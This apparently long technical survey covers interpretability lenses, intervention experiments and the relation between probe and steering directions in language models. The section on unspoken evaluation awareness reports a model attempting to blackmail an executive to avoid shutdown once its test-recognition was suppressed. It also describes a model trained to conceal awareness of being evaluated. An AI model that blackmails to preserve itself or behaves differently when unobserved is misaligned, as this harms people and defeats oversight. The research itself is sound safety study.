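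The function x³ shows why the Gaussian condition matters. If x has a standard Gaussian distribution, the average rate of change of x³ (its average Jacobian) is 3, and the best-fitting line also has a slope of 3. Now suppose that x is always very close to −1 or 1, with equal probability, so the points form two clusters near (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The average Jacobian is still about 3 because it describes small movements within the clusters. The slope of the best-fitting line falls to about 1 because the line describes the difference between them.

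The theorem also assumes that the final activation depends only on the earlier one. In a transformer, it also depends on other tokens, as in the attention head example, so the two matrices can differ even if the activations are Gaussian. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both gaps when they use the same theorem to motivate a related lens.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, explains the difference between regression and a Jacobian in terms of concepts such as basketball. If the model is processing basketball now, regression captures what it will probably be processing at the final layer, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian captures what the model would become more likely to say if "basketball" were very slightly stronger, a change too small to trigger those further computations.

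In the review's example of why later tokens matter, a model reading "Michael Jordan" retrieves facts such as "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The reviewer attributes most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to counting later tokens, because versions limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests.

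On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the results are more mixed. Yan and colleagues counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens. The full lens averaged about 19, a version with only present-position effects 17, and a version with only later-position effects 15. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect, and that in many of these pairs the two positions are the same or close together. Later-position effects therefore seem to fall mostly on nearby positions, except for those of a few positions that influence many others.

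### Results on Claude Sonnet 4.5

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens partway through "crookedly", at the fragment "ook". The top token was "orange" across a range of layers, and words such as "fruit" and "thinking" appeared at some intermediate layers. In the final layers, the reading changed to "edly", the fragment that comes next, and the output contained nothing about fruit.

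Readings change with depth in a similar way across prompts. In roughly the first third of the model, they are noisy and mostly uninterpretable, and the scores are barely more concentrated on particular tokens than random scores. Between about layer 38 and layer 92, the readings often correspond to concepts that are in neither the prompt nor the next token. In the last few layers, they show the next token, and the lens's accuracy at predicting it rises steeply.

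It isn't clear whether the early noise comes from the lens or from the model. Yan and colleagues estimate that errors from nonlinearity and non-Gaussian activations grow with a layer's distance from the output, so the lens may miss content in early layers. But Gurnee and colleagues found a change near layer 38 without using any lens. They blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about layer 38 on, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This suggests that something in the model changes at that depth, though earlier layers may still contain words the lens can't read.

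The paper also compares all three lenses on the same model. For one prompt, the model has to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only word fragments below layer 58, and the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens was best at ranking that concept near the top. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two sets and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on two of the sets.

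The ranking was different for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. But in the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b. At those layers, it mostly adds the same correction to every input, which improves the average prediction but gives no information about the particular activation being read.

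Results from outside Anthropic are partly encouraging. The commissioned review reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, although the reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post by a self-described beginner, tested two small GPT-2 models. The Jacobian lens ranked the model's next token worse than the logit lens did at all 11 tested layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one, which fits the results on Sonnet 4.5. It also did worse on the following five tokens, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that it shows what the model may say later. The post is a reason for caution with small models, but it does not refute the core claims, because the test used at most 150 sequences, did not look for intermediate concepts, and used a model family on which the logit lens works unusually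 well.

### Which lens to use

The choice of lens hardly matters for activations from the last few layers, because all three lenses converge on the next token there. The logit lens needs no fitting, so it is the obvious one to try first. Gurnee and colleagues also find it useful in the upper-middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, where it shows much of what the Jacobian lens shows.

The tuned lens suits claims about when an output becomes predictable. For the dollars question, it could show the layer at which the letter of the impatient answer becomes more probable than the other letter. Its distribution can be compared with the model's final distribution by KL divergence or by the log odds of the two letters, which makes it the easiest lens to relate to an output-level explanation. But if the lens gives the impatient letter at layer 13, it doesn't follow that the activation there pushes the model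 toward that letter.

The Jacobian lens is the better choice for that claim, or for one about an unspoken intermediate step, at least in the middle layers of a large model. When Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, was given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the lens's readings first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 came only in the final layers. An output-level explanation covers only the 49. A lens that showed only the answer would hide 21 and 42, the steps that an activation-level explanation is supposed to describe.

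The lenses can also be applied directly to a steering vector v, without an activation. Ignoring normalization, the predicted changes in the logits are Wv for the logit lens, WAv for the tuned lens and WJv for the Jacobian lens. The constant b cancels because it is the same with and without v. If the Jacobian lens turned an impatience vector mainly into the letter of the impatient answer, the vector would look like a direct push on the output, close to what the output-level explanation describes. If the lens instead gave words such as "now" and "immediately", the vector would more likely belong to an earlier stage, and the two explanations could both be true.

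Lens readings of directions can be unreliable. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted hidden behaviors in Qwen3.5-4B by fine-tuning, extracted the main directions of the change in the weights, and checked how high a word naming the behavior ranked in each reading. The Jacobian lens gave a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. It seldom helped when they combined the layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, a newer variant, did better than the logit lens in all 12 settings and put a relevant word among the top ten in 11. It sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and weights the clusters by how well their readings reveal known intermediate steps, so it needs labeled examples as well as text. Both lenses gave mixed results for directions taken from differences in activations,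 which are closer to most steering vectors.

All of these lenses also describe activations only in single tokens, a limitation that the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists for the three main ones. In one test on Sonnet 4.5, "blackmail" appeared only as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a version with about 12,700 whole words, which could show "blackmail" but sometimes skipped intermediate steps and showed the answer, as the tuned lens does. A lens can easily show that a persona vector promotes "Yes", but if the persona has no one-word name, it may appear only as scattered related words or not at all.

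## How to tell what a lens reading shows

Suppose the Jacobian lens gives "now" and "immediately" for an impatience vector. A lens ranks tokens for any vector, even a random one, so these words may reflect the lens more than the model. Before comparing them with a table of log odds, one should check whether a different lens gives the same words and whether the model's output depends on the vector.

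### Refitting the lens on different text

Tuned and Jacobian lenses both depend on the text that researchers fit them to. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) changed only this text. It fitted one Jacobian lens to 100 English web texts and another to 100 Chinese ones, then applied both to the same activations, taken from the last token of each of 80 prompts. One prompt asks in Chinese for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens gives "London" and the Chinese lens gives 伦敦, the Chinese name for London.

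Two lenses could also disagree because of chance differences between the samples of 100 texts used to fit them. To measure this effect, He and colleagues took a second model, Ministral-3-8B, and fitted two lenses for each language on sets of texts that didn't overlap. The ranges below cover four layers of each model.

| Lenses compared | Model | Prompts with different top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese Jacobian | Ministral-3-8B | 64–100% |
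| Two English Jacobian | Ministral-3-8B | 1–8% |
| Two Chinese Jacobian | Ministral-3-8B | 2–10% |
| English and Chinese Jacobian | Qwen3.5-9B | 51–80% |
| English and German Jacobian | Qwen3.5-9B | 29–80% |
| English and Chinese regression | Qwen3.5-9B | 24–94% |
| English Jacobian and English regression | Qwen3.5-9B | 49–92% |

On Ministral, changing the language matters far more than drawing a new sample in the same language. Qwen has no same-language control, but the disagreement was about as large with 300 texts per lens, so sampling noise is an unlikely cause there too. The German comparison leaves out cognates. The regression lenses are related to the tuned lens. The last row shows that the fitting method can change the top token even when the text stays the same.

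The language effect is unsurprising for the Jacobian lens, because in English text the later layers mostly turn a small change in the activation into English words.

### Breaking a token's score into features

"London" and 伦敦 have separate rows in the unembedding matrix, so a list of top tokens treats them as unrelated. Sparse Readout Prism, the method in the paper's title, looks for what the rows have in common. It writes each row as

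row = average row + weighted sum of features + remainder

A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its inputs from a few active parts, finds the features, which are directions that many rows share. For Qwen3.5-2B there are 65,536 features, and each row uses at most 256 of them. Each part of a row contributes separately to the token's logit, and the contributions add up exactly to that logit. Subtracting one token's logit from another's cancels the average row's contribution.

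For example, after "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The features account for 20.43 of this difference and the remainder for −0.06. The largest contributions come from features related to software defects.

Two lenses can rank different tokens first while showing the same content. In a made-up example, the feature (1, 0) stands for the city, (0, 1) for English and (0, −1) for Chinese. The row for "London" is (3, 1), which is three times the city feature plus the English one, and the row for 伦敦 is (3, −1). If the English lens turns an activation into (2, 0.5), "London" scores 6.5 and 伦敦 scores 5.5. If the Chinese lens turns the same activation into (2, −0.5), the scores are reversed. In both cases, the city feature contributes 6 of the top token's 6.5 points.

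Something like this often happens in the real models. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens for 51% of the prompts, but the feature with the largest contribution was the same for 75%. Across all four layers, when the top tokens differed, the largest contributor was still the same in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. He and colleagues also compared the full lists of contributions. The lists' average cosine similarity was about 0.70 between English and Chinese lenses, 0.98 to 0.99 between lenses for the same language, and below 0.10 between different concepts from the same kind of task. So a claim about shared content holds up better under refitting than a claim about a particular word, but the fitting text still affects how much each feature contributes.

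The features also have weaknesses. Across six models, they reproduced only 72% to 81% of the tested logit differences with the right sign and an error below half. A second training run can divide the same score among different features. The method doesn't use the lens's fitting text, but part of its training objective comes from English text, so it isn't entirely neutral between languages.

### Whether models think in English

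Wendler and colleagues raised this question in 2024, after the logit lens showed English words in the middle layers of Llama 2 models that were working in other languages. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar result with the Jacobian lens. When a Chinese prompt asks Sonnet 4.5 for the antonym of 小 ("small"), the English words "big" and "bigger" appear in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer, 大. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense thinks in English in those layers.

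The refitting results show that the language of a fitted lens's top tokens is not enough to identify the language of the computation. For each prompt, He and colleagues identified the most common script among the top tokens across layers. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, it was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens, even though the activations were the same. This split was less frequent when the lenses were fitted on 300 texts.

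The logit lens isn't fitted to any text, so this objection doesn't apply to Wendler's evidence, but another one does. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, raises it in his review in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He suspects that English tokens may have longer unembedding rows than their translations because they are more common. Their scores would then vary more, and English tokens would appear too often in a list of the highest scores.

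Gurnee and colleagues also found causal evidence. When they exchanged the lens directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the Chinese answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). This shows that the model uses something in those directions to choose its answer, but not that it is specifically English. As Nanda points out, a word and its translation probably have similar directions, so exchanging the English ones would also exchange much of the Chinese ones. Nanda and two collaborators used Chinese tokens as a comparison on Qwen 3.6 27B and counted the multilingual result as replicated, but they fitted their main lens to 25 prompts from the Pile, a mostly English collection. Repeating the exchange with a Chinese lens would be a better test.

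We can still conclude that the middle layers represent the concept before the final answer, in a form that overlaps with the English word. It is still unclear whether English has a special role.

### Lenses that run ahead of the model

Training the tuned lens on the model's own predictions doesn't stop it from reaching an answer before the model does.

A linear lens could rank an answer highly before the model has computed it. Nanda gives the example "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". Suppose a middle layer has represented "French" and "capital city" but has not yet combined them. If the unembedding row for "Paris" is close to the sum of these two directions, the lens will rank "Paris" highly just by adding them. Training a lens to match the model's output rewards such shortcuts wherever they work, and someone using the lens would then conclude that the model reached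 the answer at an earlier layer than it did.

The tuned lens's readings on Sonnet 4.5 fit this account. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens predicts from early layers what kind of token will come next and then shows the most likely token of that kind. On a protein sequence it showed the next letter, and on a poem it showed whitespace. Intermediate concepts such as "Mars" sometimes appeared lower in the lens's ranking, so a reader who looks only at the top token could wrongly conclude that the model skipped a step.

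Comparing the tuned lens with the Jacobian lens can reveal a suspicious case, but finding out which reading is right requires changing the activation.

### Intervening on the directions a lens uses

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens with causal basis extraction, which searches for the direction whose removal changes the lens's output most, measured by KL divergence. Removing a direction means replacing the activation's component along it with that component's average over a dataset. The method then looks for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. They then removed the same directions from the model's own activations and measured how much the model's output changed.

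At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. This is good evidence that the lens relies on information the model uses.

But the KL divergence measures only the size of a change, so it doesn't show whether an edit moves the lens and the model in the same direction. In the toy example, an attention head adds 2 to the first entry of (0, 1), and the tuned lens has learned to predict this addition from the second entry. The lens and the model both give log odds of 3 for A over B. If we set the second entry to zero, the lens no longer predicts the addition, and its log odds fall to 0. In the model, the head still adds 2 from the earlier token, and the log odds rise to 4.

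For this reason, Belrose and colleagues also checked the direction of the changes. They replaced the ten most influential components of an activation with those from a randomly chosen text and compared how the lens's and the model's output distributions changed. On Pythia 160M, the two changed in more similar ways at later layers, and the tuned lens matched the model somewhat better than the logit lens did.

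Gurnee and colleagues tested individual readings instead. At each layer, the lens scores a token using a direction called the token's lens vector. To exchange "spider" for "ant", they calculated how much of each token's vector an activation contained, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. After this swap, Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 6 rather than 8. Over 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, swaps made the appropriate new answer the most likely token in 70% of cases on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps with logit lens or tuned lens vectors succeeded less often on all three models.

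The swap may change the answer directly because the "spider" vector contains a bit of "8". If so, swapping "spider" and swapping "8" should work at the same depth. On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B did not reproduce this result, since swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda thinks the facts were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. The swaps therefore do not establish a separate intermediate step in Qwen.

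In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that they would not simply delete the answer. The most extensive removal reduced accuracy on the two-step prompts to near zero but left scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification almost unchanged.

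Even an accurate reading may show something that doesn't affect the behavior in question. When Sonnet 4.5 read eight passages in various languages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or an author who wrote in it, but when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Likewise, a direction that reads as "impatience" might affect how a model describes its choice without affecting the choice.

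A word may be missing from the lens even when the model has the information. For example, the model can break lines at the right width while no number appears in the lens, although numbers appear when it has to report the width. A failed swap also has more than one possible explanation. In a test that applied the same swap to several questions about one concept, 42 of 48 swaps between countries succeeded, but none of the 48 swaps between number words did. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or the lens vectors for them may be inaccurate.

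### Direct and total effects

A lens reading and a removal experiment can give different numbers without either being wrong. In the toy model without normalization, suppose an attention head adds (1, 0) to an activation of (0, 2). This raises the log odds of A over B from −2 to 0, so the head's direct contribution is 2. Now suppose a later layer raises the first entry to 0.75 whenever it is lower. This layer does nothing when the head is present, but when the head is removed, it changes (0, 2) to (0.75, 2), which gives log odds of −0.5. Removing the head therefore lowers the log odds by only 0.5.

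This compensation by later layers is called self-repair. Unlike an ordinary redundant component, which makes the same contribution all along, the later layer acts only when something is missing.

Applying the logit lens to the head's addition gives the direct contribution, 2. The Jacobian lens accounts for how later layers respond, but only to very small changes. Lowering the first entry from 1 to 0.99 would not trigger the backup, so the Jacobian at this activation also predicts a drop of 2. The direct contribution can also understate the effect. "Spider" may add almost nothing directly to the logit of "8", even though later layers depend on it to find the answer.

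Running the model twice with the component removed separates the component's direct effect from its total effect. In the first run, every later layer's addition is held at its original value, so the change in the output is the direct effect. In the second run, the later layers recompute their additions, so the change is the total effect. If an activation-level explanation predicts a drop of 2 and the output drops by 0.5 in the second run, the first run will show whether the prediction was wrong or later layers compensated.

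In a related control, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each unspoken concept from average activations and split it into a part that 25 lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder changed it on 28%. The researchers suspected that later layers were using the remainder to reconstruct the concept in its usual form. When they swapped the remainder again but held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect depended on what later layers did with it. Those layers carried the new concept forward, whereas self-repair in the strict sense would have restored the old one. But the same ability to rebuild a concept could undo an intervention at a single layer.

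### Predicting unspoken evaluation awareness

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Sonnet 4.5 did so in a scenario that gives an AI assistant the chance to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the prompt. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for such words, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda agrees that there is probably some effect but points out that the removal may just keep the model from writing "test", which would itself change what the model writes next.

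One striking case doesn't show how often the lens would be right on other prompts. To measure this, researchers need to know when a model has recognized a test without saying so. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to mark such cases with the symbol §. They first trained it on invented documents about models that add § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep using the symbol but stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. How often the model used the symbol depended on what the prompt said. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, § appeared in 5% of answers normally, 94% when the prompt announced an evaluation, and none when the prompt denied one.

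Donnelly and colleagues then fitted a Jacobian lens to the original model, applied it to the trained model before the symbol appeared, and scored how strongly the lens favored words about evaluation. They tried 22 ways of computing this score and measured each by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen response with the symbol scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

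| Benchmark | Best of 22 lens scores | Score based on Anthropic's word list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| BBH | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.53 |

These readings come from just before the model starts reasoning, where the lens did best. Even 0.72 probably overstates the lens's performance, because it comes from the best of many scores. The BBH result is also hard to interpret, since the first word of the prompt alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.97. Other methods did no better. The median was 0.66 for the best of ten probes and 0.63 for the best score from an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations.

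The label has limits too. The symbol tracks cues that a prompt is a test question, such as a multiple-choice format, but not suspicions about the user's intent. It appeared on nearly every question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but rarely on harmful requests, so some of the lens's apparent errors may be cases of awareness that the symbol didn't mark. The model could also recognize a test only later, during its reasoning. And training it not to mention tests may have weakened the kind of representation that the Jacobian lens detects. Still, the study is a strong reason not to treat a word such as "fake" in a reading as proof of awareness, or its absence as proof that the model was unaware. Nanda would raise the probability of awareness moderately after such a reading, which seems about right.

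### Whether an activation has a correct reading

A more basic objection is that a middle-layer activation may have no correct translation into tokens, so two lenses could disagree without either being wrong. The final activation has a definite translation because the model itself performs it. But the model never converts a middle-layer activation into tokens directly, so every lens has to add something, such as text to fit it on or an assumption about what later layers do.

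One way to define the correct reading is to run the model's remaining layers from the chosen layer onward, with attention to other tokens switched off, and take the token they produce. This method needs no text to fit a lens on, but switching off attention is as much an assumption as the choices behind other lenses. In the toy example with the attention head, it would give B, as the Jacobian lens does, although the model outputs A.

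It is better to treat each lens reading as a prediction than as the activation's single meaning. The claim "this activation means spider" is hard to test, but an experiment can show whether replacing spider with ant changes the answer from 8 to 6. Readings from two lenses can both be right if they predict the results of different experiments. If they predict different results for the same experiment, at least one is wrong.

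Some tasks also have intermediate steps that researchers know in advance. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at certain layers. Gurnee and colleagues checked those layers with activation patching and found that the values affected the computation there. According to Nanda's review, directions taken from average differences in activations, without the lens, gave the same bands of layers. That agreement would be hard to explain if the readings were only products of the lens. Impatience has no known sequence of steps, so support for a reading of an impatience vector depends much more on whether changing the vector has the effects that the reading predicts.

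## How to check whether the direction that predicts a behavior also controls it

Suppose a probe at layer 13 distinguishes a model's impatient answers from its patient ones almost perfectly. We can test whether the probe's direction also controls impatience by adding its weight vector to the activations and checking whether the model's answers become more impatient. If they don't, the activation-level explanation may still be right, because the direction that best predicts a property is often not the one that best changes it.

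Directions that predict a behavior often fail to control it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect hallucinations but steering along the probes' directions corrected none, across several architectures and model sizes. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), empathy probes worked equally well at two layers of a Qwen model, yet steering succeeded 75% of the time at one layer and 58% at the other. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), probe directions for the values a text emphasizes were almost perpendicular to the directions that steered those values, with a mean absolute cosine between 0.025 and 0.037 across layers 8 to 28.

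### Vectors and covectors

A probe's weight vector w is applied to an activation h through the dot product w·h, while a steering vector v is a displacement between activations. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but the probe's weights behave like a price per unit and the steering vector behaves like a quantity. If a shop switches from kilograms to grams, the number for a quantity of flour becomes a thousand times larger and the price per unit becomes a thousand times smaller, so the total cost stays the same. Mathematicians call an object that behaves like the quantity a vector and one that behaves like the price a covector.

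Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, apply this distinction to language models. Suppose we describe the activations in new coordinates, h′ = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. Displacements change in the same way as activations. For the probe to give the same readings as before, its weights have to change by the transposed inverse:

v′ = Av and w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw

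The product w·v is the same in both descriptions, but the angle between w and v generally isn't.

Suppose activations have two entries, the first for impatience and the second for the formality of the prompt. In these coordinates, w = (1, 0) reads impatience and v = (1, 0) increases it. Now suppose we change coordinates with a matrix A whose rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that the new first entry is impatience plus formality and the second is still formality. Raising impatience by 1 raises the sum by 1 and leaves formality alone, so v′ = (1, 0). The probe now has to subtract formality from the sum to read impatience, so w′ = (1, −1). Only the description has changed, and the dot product is still 1, but the cosine has fallen from 1 to 0.71. Steering with w′ in the new coordinates raises impatience by 2 and lowers formality by 1.

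In a real model, a concept may not have its own coordinate in the activations. A good probe may therefore need weights on coordinates that don't change with the behavior, to cancel other influences. So a cosine below 1 between the probe and the steering vector is not evidence that they represent different things.

The distinction between vectors and covectors also matters when comparing activation-level and output-level explanations. The difference of two unembedding rows is a covector, because applying it to the final activation gives the log odds of two tokens. In the toy model with tokens A, B and C, this covector was (2, −1) for A over B, and adding v = (1, 0) to the activation raised the log odds by the product of the covector and v, which is 2. A change of coordinates can change the angle between them, about 27 degrees here, but not their product, so the angle is irrelevant to whether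 the activation-level and output-level claims agree.

Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert probes into steering vectors consistently under every change of coordinates, except the useless one that turns every probe into zero. A conversion needs extra structure, such as an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. With the usual inner product, rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations doesn't change the cosine between a probe and a steering vector. Rescaling does matter when the probe's weights are themselves used as the steering vector. If all activations double, steering vectors double and probe weights halve, so adding the probe's weights gives only a quarter of the original push.

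Yao and colleagues agree that the angles in a trained model are real facts about that model, but they ask for evidence that the angles are stable across training runs before anyone generalizes from them. The problem is more serious inside attention, where a model without rotary position encoding computes exactly the same outputs if one multiplies its query vectors by an invertible matrix and its key vectors by the transposed inverse. This can change the angle between two keys, so that angle is not a property of what the model computes. This particular change doesn't affect the residual stream, where researchers usually compare probes with steering vectors.

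### What a claim about a direction has to specify

Much of this work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that all features are represented this way, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false, since some models represent the days of the week as a circle. A counterexample doesn't refute the weak version, which is hard to test because it doesn't specify which features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name a model, a location, a feature and a dataset. The choice of feature can decide the result. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62% to 75% accurate for black and white pieces, but reached 99% for "my piece" and "your piece".

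Yao and colleagues give a more abstract specification with four parts. Here it is for two claims about the dollars question:

| Part | Probe claim | Steering claim |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of coordinates that count as mere redescription | Rotations, reflections and shifts | Any invertible linear change, and shifts |
| Object and where it lives | Covector at layer 13 | Vector at layer 13 |
| Procedure that produces it | Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | Difference of means |
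| What the claim asserts | The readings separate impatient from patient answers | Adding the vector raises the log odds of the impatient letter |

After every change of coordinates in the top row, the procedure must produce the same object, transformed to match the new coordinates, and the assertion must stay true if it was true and false if it was false. The top row must also include any change that the architecture permits without affecting the model's outputs. The probe claim allows fewer changes because the penalty depends on the length of the weight vector, which most coordinate changes alter.

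Two claims are directly comparable if they allow the same changes of coordinates and concern the same kind of object in the same space. Otherwise, comparing them requires an explicit conversion that respects those changes. Without one, both claims may be correct, but neither supports the other. The mismatch in the top row is easy to fix by restricting the steering claim to the narrower set of coordinate changes. Comparing a covector with a vector requires a conversion, and so does comparing layer 13 with layer 20, even though the activations at both layers have the same number of entries.

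The same problem can arise within a single study. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a difference-of-means vector for refusal. They added it to activations, where its length matters, and separately removed activations' components along it, where only its direction matters. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues object that the two results together don't yet establish a single refusal direction.

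### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives conditions under which a direction that predicts a behavior can be converted into one that controls it. The paper uses pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or the French "roi" and "reine". If the differences between the unembedding rows of all such pairs point in the same direction, that direction is a covector that measures the log odds between the two words in each pair. An ordinary probe for gender might also learn that French texts in its training data are more often about men, but this covector contains no such correlation.

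A steering vector for gender should change gender without changing language. Its product with the gender covector must therefore be positive, and its product with the language covector must be zero. A made-up vocabulary of four words shows the difference:

| Word | Unembedding row | Logit change from adding the gender covector (1, −1) | Logit change from adding the steering vector (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
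| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| roi | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| reine | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Adding the covector favors the female words but also makes both French words less likely relative to their English counterparts, whereas adding the steering vector changes only gender.

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language can. (A change from English to French and one from English to Russian can't.) A causal inner product replaces the usual product u·w of two covectors with u·(Mw), where the matrix M makes the product zero for separable concepts. In the example, M can have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying the gender covector (1, −1) by M gives (1, 0), the steering vector for gender. Multiplying the language covector (0, 1) by M gives (1, 1), which raises the logits of both French words by 1 and leaves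 the English ones unchanged. By the theorem, a causal inner product always turns the covector that measures a concept into the vector that steers it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the result as a change of coordinates that leaves all output probabilities unchanged and lets the ordinary dot product serve as the causal inner product.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each concept must have two values, identifiable from the next word, and all its word pairs must differ in the same direction. If the model's activations have 4,096 entries, each concept also needs 4,095 others that are separable from it and whose directions, together with its own, span the whole space. Park and colleagues estimate M from the inverse covariance of the unembedding rows, which in the example gives exactly four times the M above. This estimate assumes that the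 values of separable concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary.

Their experiments on LLaMA-2 found that separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern practically everywhere, even where it should not occur. Lee and colleagues explain that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that this kind of rescaling can make vectors nearly perpendicular without any causal separability. The theorem also covers only the final layer, and impatience has no obvious list of word pairs. Whether a probe's direction at layer 13 also controls the behavior therefore has to be tested by experiment.

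### Perfect detection without control

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model, questions about made-up things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" The model invented an answer about 70% of the time, although from layer 5 onward a probe could perfectly separate these questions from questions about real things. The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of question also separated them perfectly, but adding this difference to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent answers more often.

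The researchers made a second detection direction from the unembedding rows of cautious and confident opening words, and a refusal direction from those of refusing and compliant opening words. Steering with the second detection direction lowered the rate of invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance, though some of the excess may arise because the two word lists share "I" and "The". The cosine between the two detection directions was 0.11, so there is no single detection direction to compare with the refusal direction.

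Steering worked better for output format. When asked for JSON, a data format, the model always wrapped it in code-block markers. Subtracting the unembedding row of these markers from that of an opening brace gave a direction that, when added, removed the markers on every query. None of 100 random directions or 10 directions from irrelevant token pairs did this. But the direction was almost perpendicular to a format direction computed from average activations. Cosines were therefore low both where steering worked and where it failed, and Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine doesn't predict steerability. They propose checking whether the direction that steers also detects the behavior. The unembedding direction for format distinguished the two formats almost perfectly, but the refusal direction had an AUC of only about 0.7 for made-up entities.

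### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Comparisons like these can be unfair if one direction simply disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, controlled for this by comparing directions at the strength where each caused the same average KL divergence on neutral Wikipedia sentences. They also tested a continuous family of directions instead of just two:

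direction(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, rescaled to length 1

Here Δμ is the difference between the class means, Σ describes how activations vary within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a probe that avoids noisy directions, and a large λ gives the mean difference.

The two-entry example shows why small and large values of λ give different directions. In the new coordinates, the first entry is impatience plus formality, and the second is formality alone. Suppose formality has variance s and is independent of impatience, which is constant within each class. The direction is then proportional to (1, −s/(s + λ)). It matches the probe (1, −1) at λ = 0 and approaches the steering vector (1, 0) as λ grows.

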